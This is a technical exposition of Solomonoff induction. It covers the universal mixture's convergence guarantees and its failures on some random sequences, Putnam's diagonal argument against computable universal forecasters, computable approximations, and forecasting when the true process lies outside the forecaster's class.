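The candidates in Solomonoff's mixture M are the lower semicomputable semimeasures. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising approximations that converge to its value, even if nobody can tell how close they are. To approximate M(x), one runs more and more programs in parallel and adds 2^(−length) whenever a new one prints x. Monotone machines generate all the lower semicomputable semimeasures and no others, apart from a technicality about the empty string. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that, conversely, every mixture of all these semimeasures with positive, lower semicomputable weights is the M of some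 universal machine.

### Why the candidates include semimeasures

A program can easily list all monotone machines, but no program can list exactly those that almost surely keep printing, which correspond to the computable measures. This is why M does not mix only the computable measures, though that might seem simpler. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, note that Solomonoff originally mixed proper measures, and that Levin introduced semimeasures to make the mixture itself lower semicomputable. With this change, M is one of the semimeasures in the mixture.

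The guarantee does not require the wider class. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that a mixture of the computable measures alone also learns every computable process, never loses probability, and rests on a more natural assumption about the data. The wider class has the advantage that a program can approximate M from below, but the forecasts, which are ratios of M's values, remain incomputable.

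### What M guarantees

Let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. Consider the mixture that gives each lower semicomputable semimeasure ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)). This mixture is lower semicomputable too, so it is among M's candidates and M dominates it. It follows, as Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, explain, that there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every computable μ and every string x,

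M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

The constant c depends on the universal machine but not on μ.

M therefore merges strongly with every computable process. If we treat the lost probability as the probability that the sequence ends, strong merging also means that M's probability that the sequence will ever end tends to zero. The bound on the expected total squared error, ½ ln(1/w), becomes about 0.35 · K(μ) plus a constant.

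By the earlier halving argument, M makes at most as many wrong guesses about a deterministic sequence as there are bits in any program that prints it on the chosen machine. A shorter program gives a lower limit, but Leike notes that no algorithm can find the lowest limit, because K is incomputable.

### Doubts that fade slowly

The total error can be finite even when convergence is very slow. Given any program that prints at least n symbols, one can write a longer program that runs it and stops after the nth symbol. The extra length is K(n), the length of the shortest description of n, plus a constant. Wood and colleagues deduce that after any string of length n, M gives probability at least c · 2^(−K(n)) to the possibility that nothing follows, for some positive constant c. So even on a computable sequence, M's probability for the correct next symbol is at most 1 − c · 2^(−K(n)).

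K(n) is very irregular. The number 2^1,000,000 has a short description, while most numbers of that size need about a million bits. The lower bound on doubt is therefore far higher at step 2^1,000,000 than at a typical step nearby.

No computable rate of convergence bounds all these doubts. If a positive computable function f(n) tends to zero, then for each k a program can search for the first n at which f(n) is at most 2^(−k). Describing this n takes only a fixed search program and a description of k, which together need about 2 log₂ k bits plus a constant. M's doubt at that step is therefore at least of order 1/k², which is much larger than 2^(−k) once k is large, so M's doubt exceeds f(n) infinitely often.

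M's error on a computable sequence does not exceed the limit at every step. Leike gives a formula that would make convergence this slow throughout, but it can't be right. The errors would then eventually stay above 1/t and have an infinite sum, but the error bound makes their sum finite, so large errors must be rare.

Relative errors matter most for judging rare events. In an example from Hutter and Muchnik, a 1 occurs at toss n with probability 1/(2n³), so the sequence is all zeros with probability 0.45. Along that sequence, M gives a 1 at toss n a probability of at least order 1/n². The difference between the two probabilities goes to zero, but M overestimates the chance of a 1 by a factor that grows at least in proportion to n.

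### The choice of machine

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own M. Any two can simulate each other, so switching machines changes K by at most an additive constant and M by at most a constant factor. But these constants can be arbitrarily large, depending on which machines are chosen.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* illustrates this with a deliberately bad universal computer, which runs an ordinary one when the input begins with 1. Suppose the machine prints one particular million-bit string when the input begins with 0. Its M gives that string a probability of at least 1/2, while an ordinary machine might give it about 2^(−1,000,000). This barely weakens the guarantee, because every ordinary program becomes only one bit longer and the limit on wrong guesses rises by one. A machine that runs ordinary programs only after a particular million-bit prefix would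 raise the limit by a million. Predictions from every such machine still converge eventually, but no finite number of observations is enough for all of them.

Sterkenburg reports that for every pair of versions of M, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge to each other. The ratio of the probabilities they assign to a string always stays between two positive constants, so the difference between their average logarithmic losses per symbol goes to zero. But the ratio can keep rising and falling between those constants, and each change means that the two versions gave the next symbol different probabilities. The sequences on which the forecasts never converge have probability zero under any computable μ, because both versions converge to μ with probability 1.

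### Random sequences on which M fails

The guarantee allows exceptions with total probability zero, which leaves open whether those sequences are all untypical of μ. Martin-Löf randomness is the standard way to make "typical" precise. A test for μ is a list of sets of sequences. The nth set has μ-probability at most 2^(−n), and one program, given n, can enumerate the initial strings whose extensions make up that set. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set on the list, and it is Martin-Löf random for μ if it fails no test. The random sequences together have μ-probability 1, and they obey every law of probability that such a test can check, including the law of large numbers.

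Levin showed that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ exactly when the likelihood ratio M(x_1…x_t)/μ(x_1…x_t) never exceeds some constant. Dominance also keeps this ratio above a positive constant. These bounds do not imply that M's forecasts converge on every random sequence, because a bounded ratio can oscillate forever.

Hutter and Muchnik constructed a case in which it does. They define a sequence α for a fair coin one symbol at a time. The nth symbol is 0 if M gives the string extended by 0 a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. Either way, M gives the new string no more than its fair-coin probability, so α is random.

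They then restrict a fair coin to the sequences that come before α in dictionary order. This semimeasure is lower semicomputable, because better approximations to M only move the approximation of α later in the order. Wherever α has a 0, any sequence that matches α up to that place and then has a 1 comes after α, so the restricted coin predicts 0 with certainty. A mixture with weight 8/9 on the restricted coin and 1/9 on M is also a universal prior. Whenever α has a 0 followed by a 1, which happens at about a quarter of positions, this prior gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2.

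This left open whether a better choice of weights could avoid the problem. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no choice can, because every universal mixture fails to converge on some sequence that is Martin-Löf random for the fair coin. Their follow-up paper, *On Martin-Löf (non-)convergence of Solomonoff's universal mixture* (2015), shows that on some such sequences the error exceeds a fixed ε at a share of positions that does not tend to zero, so even the average error does not vanish. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends Hutter and Muchnik's result, and one of Lattimore and Hutter's, from the fair coin to any computable process whose next-symbol probabilities stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1.

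These failures don't contradict the convergence theorem, because a fair coin produces α with probability 0. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that every universal prior converges on all 2-random sequences, which pass even tests that may consult the answers to the halting problem, so α is not 2-random. Like the Martin-Löf random sequences, the 2-random sequences together have probability 1. The failures refute only the stronger claim that M converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

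Hutter and Muchnik construct a different prior that does satisfy that claim, a lower semicomputable semimeasure W whose forecasts converge on every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for a computable process. W mixes only measures and semimeasures that are close to being measures, and it does not dominate every semimeasure that M dominates. According to Lattimore and Hutter, W's rate of convergence is unknown.

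### Normalising the forecasts

Since M's forecasts for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1, Solomonoff proposed dividing each by their sum. For the small machine above, the forecasts of 1/2 and 1/6 become 3/4 and 1/4. Normalising never lowers the probability of a string, so the new prior still dominates every computable measure and keeps the guarantee, but it is no longer lower semicomputable.

The normalised prior can predict better than M when only part of the data follows a rule. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) considers sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary and may follow no computable process. The normalised probability of the correct even bit always converges to 1. The same holds for any computable rule that sometimes makes no prediction but is always right when it makes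 one. On some of the sequences with repeated bits, M's own probability for the correct even bit does not tend to 1. M's probability for the wrong bit becomes negligible compared with its probability for the right one, so the shortfall must come from programs that stop. Guessing the likelier symbol therefore still gets the even bits right from some point on, although bets based on M's probabilities may keep undervaluing the correct bit.

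Normalising also affects how evidence bears on general hypotheses. Leike reports that on a computable sequence of observations, there are infinitely many steps at which seeing a black raven would lower the probability that M gives to "all ravens are black", but only finitely many after normalisation. But the 2015 paper proves that the failures on Martin-Löf random sequences also occur with normalised mixtures.

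### Dominance and simplicity

Sterkenburg disputes the common claim that M succeeds because it favours simplicity. Short programs contribute more to M than long ones, so many writers present it as a formal version of Occam's razor, but the proof of convergence uses only dominance, for which any positive weight is enough. One could give a weight of 1/2 to a process with a million-bit description, divide the rest among all the other candidates, and still learn every computable process.

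The link between a program's length and its weight also depends on feeding the machine fair coin tosses. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proved that the same class of priors results from any computable source of random input that gives each infinite sequence probability zero. If the input comes from a coin that lands 1 nine times in ten, a program of 1,000 ones has weight 2⁻¹⁵², while an equally long program of zeros has weight 2⁻³³²². The resulting prior is still the M of some other machine fed fair tosses. Sterkenburg argues that if the same prior can be described with or without a preference for short programs, it is unclear what that preference contributes.

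Hutter and Muchnik's derivation of the constant 2^(−K(μ)) supplies the best reply, though they were not writing about this dispute. The size of the weights affects the number of errors but not whether the predictions converge. Suppose a prior gives the ith candidate on a list a weight of 2^(−i). For the millionth candidate, that weight alone gives a bound of about 347,000 on the total squared error. But the list also contains the mixture with weights 2^(−K), and describing the number one million takes at most about 40 bits plus a constant, so the bound drops to about 14 plus a constant. The same reasoning applies to every version of M, whatever its stated weights and whatever random source feeds its machine. A process with a short description always has a low bound on errors, up to a constant, so simplicity is part of what dominance over this class means.

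This reply works for the speed of learning, but the constant limits what it can establish. For any particular process, one can build a universal machine on which its description is short, so whether M learns one given process faster than another depends on the choice of machine. The convergence theorem gives no reason to prefer one machine to another.

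## The diagonal argument against a computable universal forecaster

Solomonoff's prior M learns every computable process, but no program can compute its forecasts. An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that every forecaster with M's reach has the same defect. Putnam (1963), in *'Degree of confirmation' and inductive logic*, was attacking Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly any body of evidence supports a given prediction. In simplified form, the argument makes two demands on a forecaster:

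1. On every computable sequence, its probability for the correct next symbol eventually rises above 1/2 and stays there.
2. A program can compute its forecasts.

The learning demand is much weaker than merging, which would require the probability to tend to 1. Even so, no computable forecaster can meet it.

### A sequence built against the forecaster

For any computable forecaster, we can write a program that produces a binary sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, the program computes the forecast given the symbols so far and writes the symbol with the lower probability, or a 0 if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because a program produces it. But the forecaster never gives the next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it doesn't learn the sequence.

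Here are the first four steps against Laplace's rule, which forecasts a 1 with probability (h + 1)/(t + 2) after h ones in t symbols:

| Step | Symbols so far | Forecast of a 1 | Forecast of a 0 | Symbol written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 01 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 010 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 1 |

The sequence alternates forever. Laplace's rule merges weakly with every coin, but it counts symbols and ignores their order, so after a million alternating symbols it still forecasts 1/2.

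Putting half the prior weight on the alternating sequence and half on Laplace's rule gives a forecaster that learns to expect alternation. But the same construction now produces 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The opening 1 rules out the alternating candidate, which starts with a 0, so the forecaster follows Laplace's rule from then on. If we added this sequence to the prior too, the construction would produce another sequence that the new forecaster fails to predict.

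(If a program can compute the forecasts only to a requested precision, it may be unable to recognise an exact tie. It is enough to compute each forecast to within 0.01 and write the symbol that looks less likely, whose probability is then at most 0.51.)

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, state the contradiction in terms of dominance. The forecaster gives the first t symbols of the sequence a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ, while a prior that dominates every computable measure would keep this probability above some positive constant as t grows. Almost-weak merging fails too, because every forecast is off by at least 1/2. The construction can start after any finite string, so however well a computable forecaster has done so far, some computable continuation makes every later forecast off by at least 1/2.

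### How complicated the blind spot is

The program that produces the sequence consists of the forecaster's own program and a few fixed instructions. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) deduces from this that a forecaster able to learn every sequence with a program of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long. Legg considers forecasters that simply guess the next symbol, and shows that about n + 2 log₂ n bits are enough. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,020 bits, plus a constant.

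The forecaster that achieves this stores the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. At each step it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed enough symbols, then follows the first one that agrees with the data. No algorithm can compute the stored number for every n. Legg proves that no consistent formal system can prove, once n is large enough, that any particular program learns all these sequences. If one could, a short program could search for the proof and print the forecaster, which would then have a description too short for a forecaster that learns them all. Legg estimates that this limit begins at around n = 1,000.

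The sequences that require such long forecasters are extremely slow to compute. Legg describes a single short forecaster that learns every sequence for which some program prints the nth symbol within 2ⁿ steps, for all large n. That forecaster is too slow to be practical, however, and any practical one fails on a sequence that is easy to compute. If a forecaster needs one second per forecast, a program can print about one symbol per second of a sequence that the forecaster fails to learn.

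### Rejecting the demand to learn everything

Carnap replied that a forecaster need not learn every computable sequence. One of Putnam's examples was a pattern that marks exactly the prime-numbered positions. Carnap answered that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, as Sterkenburg (2018) recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Carnap wanted a forecaster to learn only laws under which a symbol's probability depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. A computable forecaster can learn that class in the almost-weak sense, for instance by mixing versions of Laplace's rule that keep separate counts for each recent context. Putnam objected that existing scientific methods could discover the prime pattern, so an adequate formal method should be able to as well.

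Putnam also believed that ordinary scientific practice meets both demands. Scientists propose hypotheses over time and predict with the earliest one that still fits the data. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method eventually settles on it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that the method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable sequences and nothing else, so a supply that includes them all may have to be incomputable. A Bayesian with access to the same supply would do just as well.

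### Why semimeasures seem to escape

A similar argument shows that no computable function that always gives an answer can imitate every such function. If f did, with f(i, x) equal to the ith function's answer to input x, then f(x, x) + 1 would also be computable and always give an answer, but it would differ from the ith function at input i. The argument fails when functions that sometimes give no answer are included, because f(x, x) + 1 may then be undefined. A universal computer can imitate all of these functions, including itself.

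Levin's move from measures to semimeasures works the same way. No computable measure dominates all computable measures, because the sequence built against it is a counterexample. But the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which programs can approximate from below, include M, and M dominates all of them.

The construction fails against M because the program can't determine which symbol to write. Its approximations to M(x0) and M(x1) both keep rising, and the lower one may still overtake the other. The sequence that always takes M's less likely symbol exists, but it isn't computable, so M's guarantee doesn't cover it.

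### A diagonal argument against M's forecasts

Forecasts are ratios such as M(x1)/M(x). When a program approximates the numerator and denominator from below, its estimate of the ratio can fall as well as rise, because a rise in the denominator lowers it. Leike and Hutter proved that no other program can approximate the forecasts from below either, and Sterkenburg gives a simpler proof that adapts Putnam's original argument.

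Suppose such a program existed. It could confirm in a finite time that a forecast is above 1/2, although it could never confirm that a forecast is not. We can then construct a sequence as follows:

- Search for a number of ones after which M's forecast of another 1 is above 1/2. The search succeeds because M learns the endless run of ones. Write that many ones, followed by a 0.
- Search for a number of further ones after which the forecast of another 1 is again above 1/2. This also succeeds, because the string so far followed by endless ones is a computable sequence. Write those ones and another 0.
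- Continue in the same way forever.

The resulting sequence is computable, and M gives each of its infinitely many zeros a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the fact that M learns every computable sequence, so the program cannot exist.

M's forecasts are only limit computable. This means that some program produces estimates that converge to the forecast, but nobody can tell how close the current estimate is, and the next may be worse. The same is true of Solomonoff's normalised version of M. Leike and Hutter also consider removing the contribution of every program that stops printing, but for some universal machines the resulting prior isn't even limit computable.

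### Stronger oracles

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. A program with this oracle can compute every limit-computable function, including M's forecasts, so it can also produce the sequence that always continues with the symbol to which M assigns the lower probability. M fails on this sequence, although it still learns every sequence that an ordinary program can compute.

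Learning all the sequences that programs with a halting oracle can compute would require a stronger oracle, one that answers whether those programs stop. The same construction then works against the new forecaster. Semimeasures don't help at the higher levels either. At each level some semimeasure dominates the rest, but its forecasts require the next oracle up. Sterkenburg concludes that no level of this hierarchy contains a forecaster that learns everything computable at its own level. (Reflective oracles avoid the regress by answering at random in borderline cases.)

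Every computable forecaster therefore fails to predict some computable sequence, so a forecaster that succeeds on all computable sequences can't itself be computable. Approximating M step by step doesn't avoid this problem, because a forecast is needed by some deadline and something has to determine when to stop improving the estimate. Sterkenburg points out that if a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, so it fails on some computable sequence. If no program could decide this, the approximation doesn't make M's forecasts available.

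### From reliability to optimality

So far the goal has been reliability, meaning success on every computable process. Reliability guarantees success on real data only if a computable process generates them. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as anyone knows, nature isn't bound by the computational limits that statisticians face.

Optimality avoids this assumption by requiring success only where some computable method succeeds. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction similarly, arguing that nobody can show it will work, but that it will work if any method does.

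Bayesian mixtures have a property that seems to provide exactly this. Measure a forecaster's loss on a string x by −log₂ of the probability it gives x. If a mixture ξ gives a forecaster ν the weight w, then ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x), so

loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of ν on x + log₂(1/w).

With w = 2⁻²⁰, the mixture's cumulative loss never exceeds ν's by more than 20 bits on any sequence. If ν's total loss on an infinite sequence is finite, the mixture's is too, so the probability it assigns to the correct next symbol tends to 1.

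A mixture of all computable forecasters would therefore be optimal. Sterkenburg objects that this mixture is not computable, so it does not belong to the class in which it was supposed to be optimal. No computable forecaster can take its place, because each one loses at least one bit per symbol on the sequence built against it, while another computable forecaster predicts that sequence perfectly.

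M belongs to the class of semimeasures that it dominates, which seems to meet the objection. But a prediction method has to issue forecasts, and M's forecasts are only limit computable. M is therefore an allowed method only if limit-computable methods are allowed, and in that case it is not optimal, because one of them perfectly predicts the sequence built against M. One could instead define the allowed methods as those derived from lower semicomputable semimeasures, but Sterkenburg finds this an unnatural account of what a prediction method is.

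The diagonal argument rules out a best forecaster among all computable ones, but not a best one relative to a shorter list. If a program can list some computable forecasters and their weights, their mixture is computable and the bound above holds for each of them. The mixture still predicts the sequence built against it badly, but so does every forecaster on the list. The mixture loses about 1,000 bits on the first 1,000 symbols of that sequence, so a listed forecaster with weight 2⁻²⁰ loses at least about 980, compared with 1,000 for a forecaster that treats each symbol as a fair coin flip.

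### M as an ideal to approximate

Defenders of M reply that an ideal can be useful even if nobody can reach it. Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for induction systems and wrote in 2009 that its incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". One can limit the length and running time of the programs in the mixture, and the results converge to M as the limits grow.

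Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that this reply undermines the defence against the objection that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary. That defence relies on all versions of M almost surely agreeing in the long run. Computable approximations need not agree, because each gives probability zero to some computable sequence that another may give positive probability.

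The two forecasters from the start of this section are a simple example. One uses Laplace's rule, and the other puts half its weight on the alternating sequence. The second therefore gives probability 1/2 to the data alternating forever. If the data do alternate forever, its forecasts will converge to the pattern while the first forecaster's stay near 1/2. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same events, but Neth notes that these would all exclude some of the same computable sequences.

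Sterkenburg adds that advice to approximate M gives almost no guidance, because for any computable forecaster, one can choose a universal machine and limits on its programs under which that forecaster counts as an approximation of M.

Motivated by neural networks trained to predict sequences, Li and Teng (*Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, 2026) study forecasters that approximate a universal mixture. They measure a forecaster's shortfall by η, its expected extra loss when the data come from the mixture. They prove that the forecaster's total squared error on a process μ is at most of order K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ), where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. For a process with weight 2⁻²⁰, an η of a thousandth of a bit raises the upper limit on this error from 6.9 to about 586.

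Errors of this size can occur because the mixture gives little weight to rare histories. Suppose the true sequence is deterministic and begins with a string to which the mixture gives probability 2⁻²⁰. Suppose also that a forecaster copies the mixture, except that it forecasts 1/2 for each of the next 1,048 symbols of that sequence. Its expected extra loss under the mixture is below a thousandth of a bit, but all 1,048 of those forecasts are off by 1/2.

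The bound also shows that no computable forecaster can stay within a finite gap of the universal mixture forever. If one did, its total error would be finite on every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out.

Li and Teng's result for average performance is much more favourable. If processes occur in proportion to their prior weights, the average excess error is only of order η. If they occur in other proportions, but none is more than C times as common as its weight implies, the excess is at most of order log C + C · η. Approximating M can therefore work well on average if the prior weights roughly match how often different processes occur.

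## What happens when the true process is outside the forecaster's class

Even an exact version of M is guaranteed to learn only computable processes, and a mixture over a shorter list is guaranteed to learn even fewer. When the true process is outside the class, the forecaster's errors depend on how closely the candidates can approximate it. These errors can range from being wrong only about the infinite future to making forecasts that are all badly wrong.

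### A coin of incomputable bias

Only countably many biases are computable, so almost every coin is outside M's class. M still predicts such coins well because it dominates Laplace's rule, a computable forecaster that predicts them well. Whatever the coin's bias, Laplace's rule gives each string of length n at least 1/(n + 1) times its true probability. If M gives the rule a weight of 2⁻²⁰, M's expected total squared error over n tosses is at most ½ ln(n + 1) + 6.9, or about 13.8 for a million tosses. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* generalizes this by showing that any bound on the relative entropy of a computable mixture also holds for M, up to an additive constant, even if the true process is incomputable.

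M therefore merges almost weakly with every coin. Leike reaches the same conclusion using coins with rational bias, which are all in M's class and whose biases come arbitrarily close to the true bias.

M also merges weakly for almost every bias, meaning that any exceptions form a set of total length zero. Laplace's rule describes a process that draws a bias uniformly between 0 and 1 and then repeatedly tosses a coin with that bias. This process is computable, so M merges strongly with it. With probability 1, M's forecasts therefore approach those of Laplace's rule, which in turn approach the drawn bias.

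Strong merging fails for every incomputable bias r. For some of these r, M gives positive probability to the proportion of ones tending to r, so a zero probability for that event can't explain the failure in general. *Asymptotic Density and Computably Enumerable Sets* (2013) cites a theorem that the limiting proportions of computable sequences are exactly the limit-computable numbers between 0 and 1, some of which are incomputable. If r is one of these incomputable numbers, some computable sequence has the limiting proportion r, and M gives that sequence a positive probability.

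The correct explanation concerns how closely the proportion of ones follows r as the tosses accumulate. After n tosses, the proportion is within 1/√n of r with probability at least 3/4. For each n = 4, 16, 64 and so on, we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into bands of width 1/√n. With probability at least 3/4, the proportion falls in the band containing r or a neighbouring one. We call these bands the target for n.

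Suppose M gave the target a probability above some fixed δ for every n. For any n, at most 3/δ groups of three neighbouring bands can have a probability above δ, because the bands' probabilities sum to at most 1 and each band belongs to at most three groups. With δ = 0.01, that is at most 300 groups, although there are about a million bands at n = 4²⁰. A program can find these groups by approximating M from below. It can discard any group whose middle band doesn't lie inside the middle band of a group found at each smaller n.

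The program can't directly determine when its list for a given n is complete. But there is a largest number m such that m groups survive at infinitely many n. A program with m built in can search among sufficiently large n for those at which m groups turn up, and at those n the list is complete. This leaves finitely many candidates for r, and a finite amount of further information picks out the right one. The program could then compute r to any precision, which contradicts the assumption that r is incomputable.

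So no fixed δ works, and for every j there is some n_j at which M gives the target a probability of at most 2⁻ʲ. Because the bounds 2⁻ʲ have a finite sum, M gives probability zero to the event that the proportion hits the target at infinitely many of these n_j. The true probability of this event is at least 3/4, so absolute continuity fails, and therefore so does strong merging.

The true probability of this event is 1. Reordering finitely many tosses doesn't affect whether the event occurs, and for independent tosses of one coin, any event with that property has probability 0 or 1. M's error about the whole future is therefore 1 at every date, even while its forecasts of the next toss are excellent.

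### A sequence that is only partly lawful

Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, as in the earlier example, and an adversary chooses the odd-numbered bits. Lattimore and colleagues remark that any child would soon predict the even-numbered bits, but M's probability for the correct bit may not converge to 1.

The construction first builds a string after which M gives almost no probability to either continuation. For a given number n, it begins with the empty string and approximates M from below. Whenever it finds that adding one of the two symbols would give a string with probability above 2⁻ⁿ, it adds the other symbol instead. Each step excludes a set of continuations with probability above 2⁻ⁿ. These sets don't overlap, so there are fewer than 2ⁿ steps. When the process stops at some string z, each one-symbol extension of z has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

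The string z itself is much more probable. A program that contains n can carry out the same process and print each symbol as it is added, without determining whether another will follow. Describing n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so M(z) is at least of order 1/n². For n = 100, the conditional probability that anything follows z is then 2⁻⁸⁶, up to a constant factor.

Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings, making each one extreme enough to outweigh the effect of the symbols before it. Along the resulting sequence, M repeatedly assigns a probability near 1 to the sequence ending immediately. They then write every symbol twice, so that the sequence obeys the repetition rule. Any program that prints the first k symbols of the original sequence and stops can be converted into one that prints the doubled version and stops halfway through the kth pair. At infinitely many pairs,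 M therefore assigns a probability above some fixed level to the sequence stopping just before the even bit.

This failure may depend on the choice of universal prior. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) think it occurs for some but not all of the semimeasures that dominate all the others.

Normalising M removes the probability of stopping, which leaves only the probability of the wrong bit to bound. Because the rule is computable, we can detect the first wrong bit a program prints and cut off its output there. Each shortened program then prints just one finite string. Together, these programs give a string x a probability of at most order 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops. The correct continuation has a much higher probability under M, because the ratio of 2^(−K(x)) to M(x) tends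 to zero along every infinite sequence. The normalised probability of the wrong bit therefore tends to zero.

Lattimore and colleagues learned of that last fact about the ratio, an unpublished result, through private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version, and they give a different proof that also supplies the first rates of convergence. Let k be the length of a program that checks whether a string obeys the pattern. The total squared error on the bits that the pattern fixes is at most of order k⁴ · 4ᵏ. When the whole sequence is computable, even the unsquared errors add up to at most about 0.69 times the length of its program, plus a constant. No such limit exists for partial patterns. Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe one for which the unsquared errors over N symbols can add up to nearly order log N.

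The bound is much smaller for classification, where the forecaster sees an input, predicts its label and then learns the correct label. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of sorting films into black-and-white and colour. The sorting rule may be simple even if no simple process describes which films come up, so a bound that depends on the complexity of both is of little use. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the total squared error on the labels is at most of order k³ log⁴ k. For k = 20, this is about 3 million, compared with about 10¹⁷ for general patterns, ignoring constants. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a polynomial bound holds for every pattern.

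These results require the rule to be computable and to hold without exception. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that convergence can fail if the rule runs forever when it makes no prediction, instead of halting and signalling that it makes none. They also asked whether normalised M learns random partial rules, such as one under which each even bit repeats its predecessor with probability 0.9. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) answers this question for a forecaster with a reflective oracle but not for the ordinary one.

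### A fair coin and two wrong candidates

In both of the previous cases, some candidate or computable method in the class captures what there is to learn. Now suppose that a coin is fair, and the forecaster allows only biases of 1/3 and 2/3, with equal starting weights. The odds in favour of bias 2/3 are then always

2^(number of ones − number of zeros).

For a fair coin, the lead of ones over zeros is a symmetric random walk, which reaches every integer infinitely often with probability 1. The forecaster is more than 99.9% certain of bias 2/3 whenever ones lead by ten and just as certain of bias 1/3 whenever zeros lead by ten, so it switches between the two infinitely often.

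The forecaster also spends most of its time nearly certain of one of the two false coins. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 93% chance that it is more than 99.9% certain of one of them, and after a million tosses the chance is above 99%. When it is this certain, its forecasts are off by almost 1/6. The share of time it spends undecided tends to zero, so its average error tends to 1/6 and it doesn't merge with the truth in any sense.

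The favoured coin changes only about 40 times in 10,000 tosses on average, and the changes tend to come in clusters. In about 41% of long runs, the forecaster favours the same coin at least 90% of the time. Someone who looked only at the weights could easily conclude, wrongly, that the forecaster had learned the bias.

The likelihood ratio Y_t measures the forecaster's loss. A 1 and a 0 together multiply each candidate's probability by 1/3 · 2/3 = 2/9 and the true probability by 1/4. When ones and zeros are balanced, Y_t shrinks by a factor of 8/9 every two tosses, a loss of ½ log₂(9/8), or about 0.085 bits per toss. An imbalance reduces the loss because it fits one of the candidates better, but typical imbalances grow only as √t, so they don't affect the long-run rate. After 10,000 tosses, the average loss is about 810 bits. Y_t falls exponentially, so weak dominance fails too.

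The oscillation depends on the two candidates being equally wrong. If the true bias were 0.55, the lead of ones over zeros would grow by an average of one every ten tosses, and the forecaster would settle permanently on bias 2/3. In general, when the candidates are finitely many coins, the weight concentrates on the one with the lowest relative entropy from the true coin, provided there is no tie. The forecaster's predictions then settle but remain wrong by a fixed amount.

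Adding the fair coin to the forecaster's class would correct both errors, which more data alone can't do. Even with a starting weight of only 2⁻²⁰, the fair coin would overtake the other two coins after about 235 tosses split evenly between ones and zeros.

### What holds on every sequence

On the sequence built against it in Putnam's diagonal argument, the forecaster loses at least one bit per symbol, about twelve times the rate in the two-coin example.

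The earlier bound on logarithmic loss still holds in this case, as Sterkenburg emphasises. A mixture's total loss exceeds that of any candidate with weight w by at most log₂(1/w) bits. This bound assumes nothing about the true process, not even that one exists. For example, the two-coin forecaster's total loss is at most one bit more than that of the better of its two coins, whatever the data.

This guarantee compares the forecaster only with its own candidates, and it doesn't limit how badly the best of them predicts. In the two-coin example, the forecaster meets the guarantee while losing 0.085 bits per toss forever to someone who knows the coin is fair.

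The forecaster can also fail to converge when one of its candidates does. Sterkenburg notes that one might hope for a mixture to converge on every sequence on which some candidate converges, but that this is too much to ask. A simple example shows why. Suppose the data are an endless run of ones, and two candidates start with equal weights:

- The steady candidate gives the t-th symbol a probability of 1 − 1/(t + 1) of being a 1, so its forecasts converge to the truth.
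- The erratic candidate is certain of a 1 except at t = 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it gives a 1 probability 1/2.

Just before toss 2ᵏ, the steady candidate has given the data a probability of 1/2ᵏ and the erratic one 2/2ᵏ. The erratic candidate therefore has two-thirds of the weight, and the mixture gives the next 1 a probability of only about 2/3. This happens at every power of two. The mixture's total loss is still guaranteed to be within one bit of the steady candidate's. This guarantee doesn't rule out the recurring errors, because the steady candidate's own total loss grows without limit.

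A low logarithmic loss doesn't guarantee good guesses either. Suppose candidate A always gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.51, while candidate B gives it 0.9 in four of every five periods and 0.3 in the fifth. B's average loss is about 0.47 bits per symbol and A's is about 0.97, so nearly all the weight moves to B. The mixture then guesses wrong a fifth of the time, although A never guesses wrong. If the true process were one of the candidates, the bound on excess wrong guesses would keep the mixture's long-run share of wrong guesses from exceeding that of a forecaster who knew the true process.

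### Incomplete models

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) proposes a forecaster that learns whatever true regularities it can describe. This goal lies between knowing the whole process and only predicting as well as the candidates on a list.

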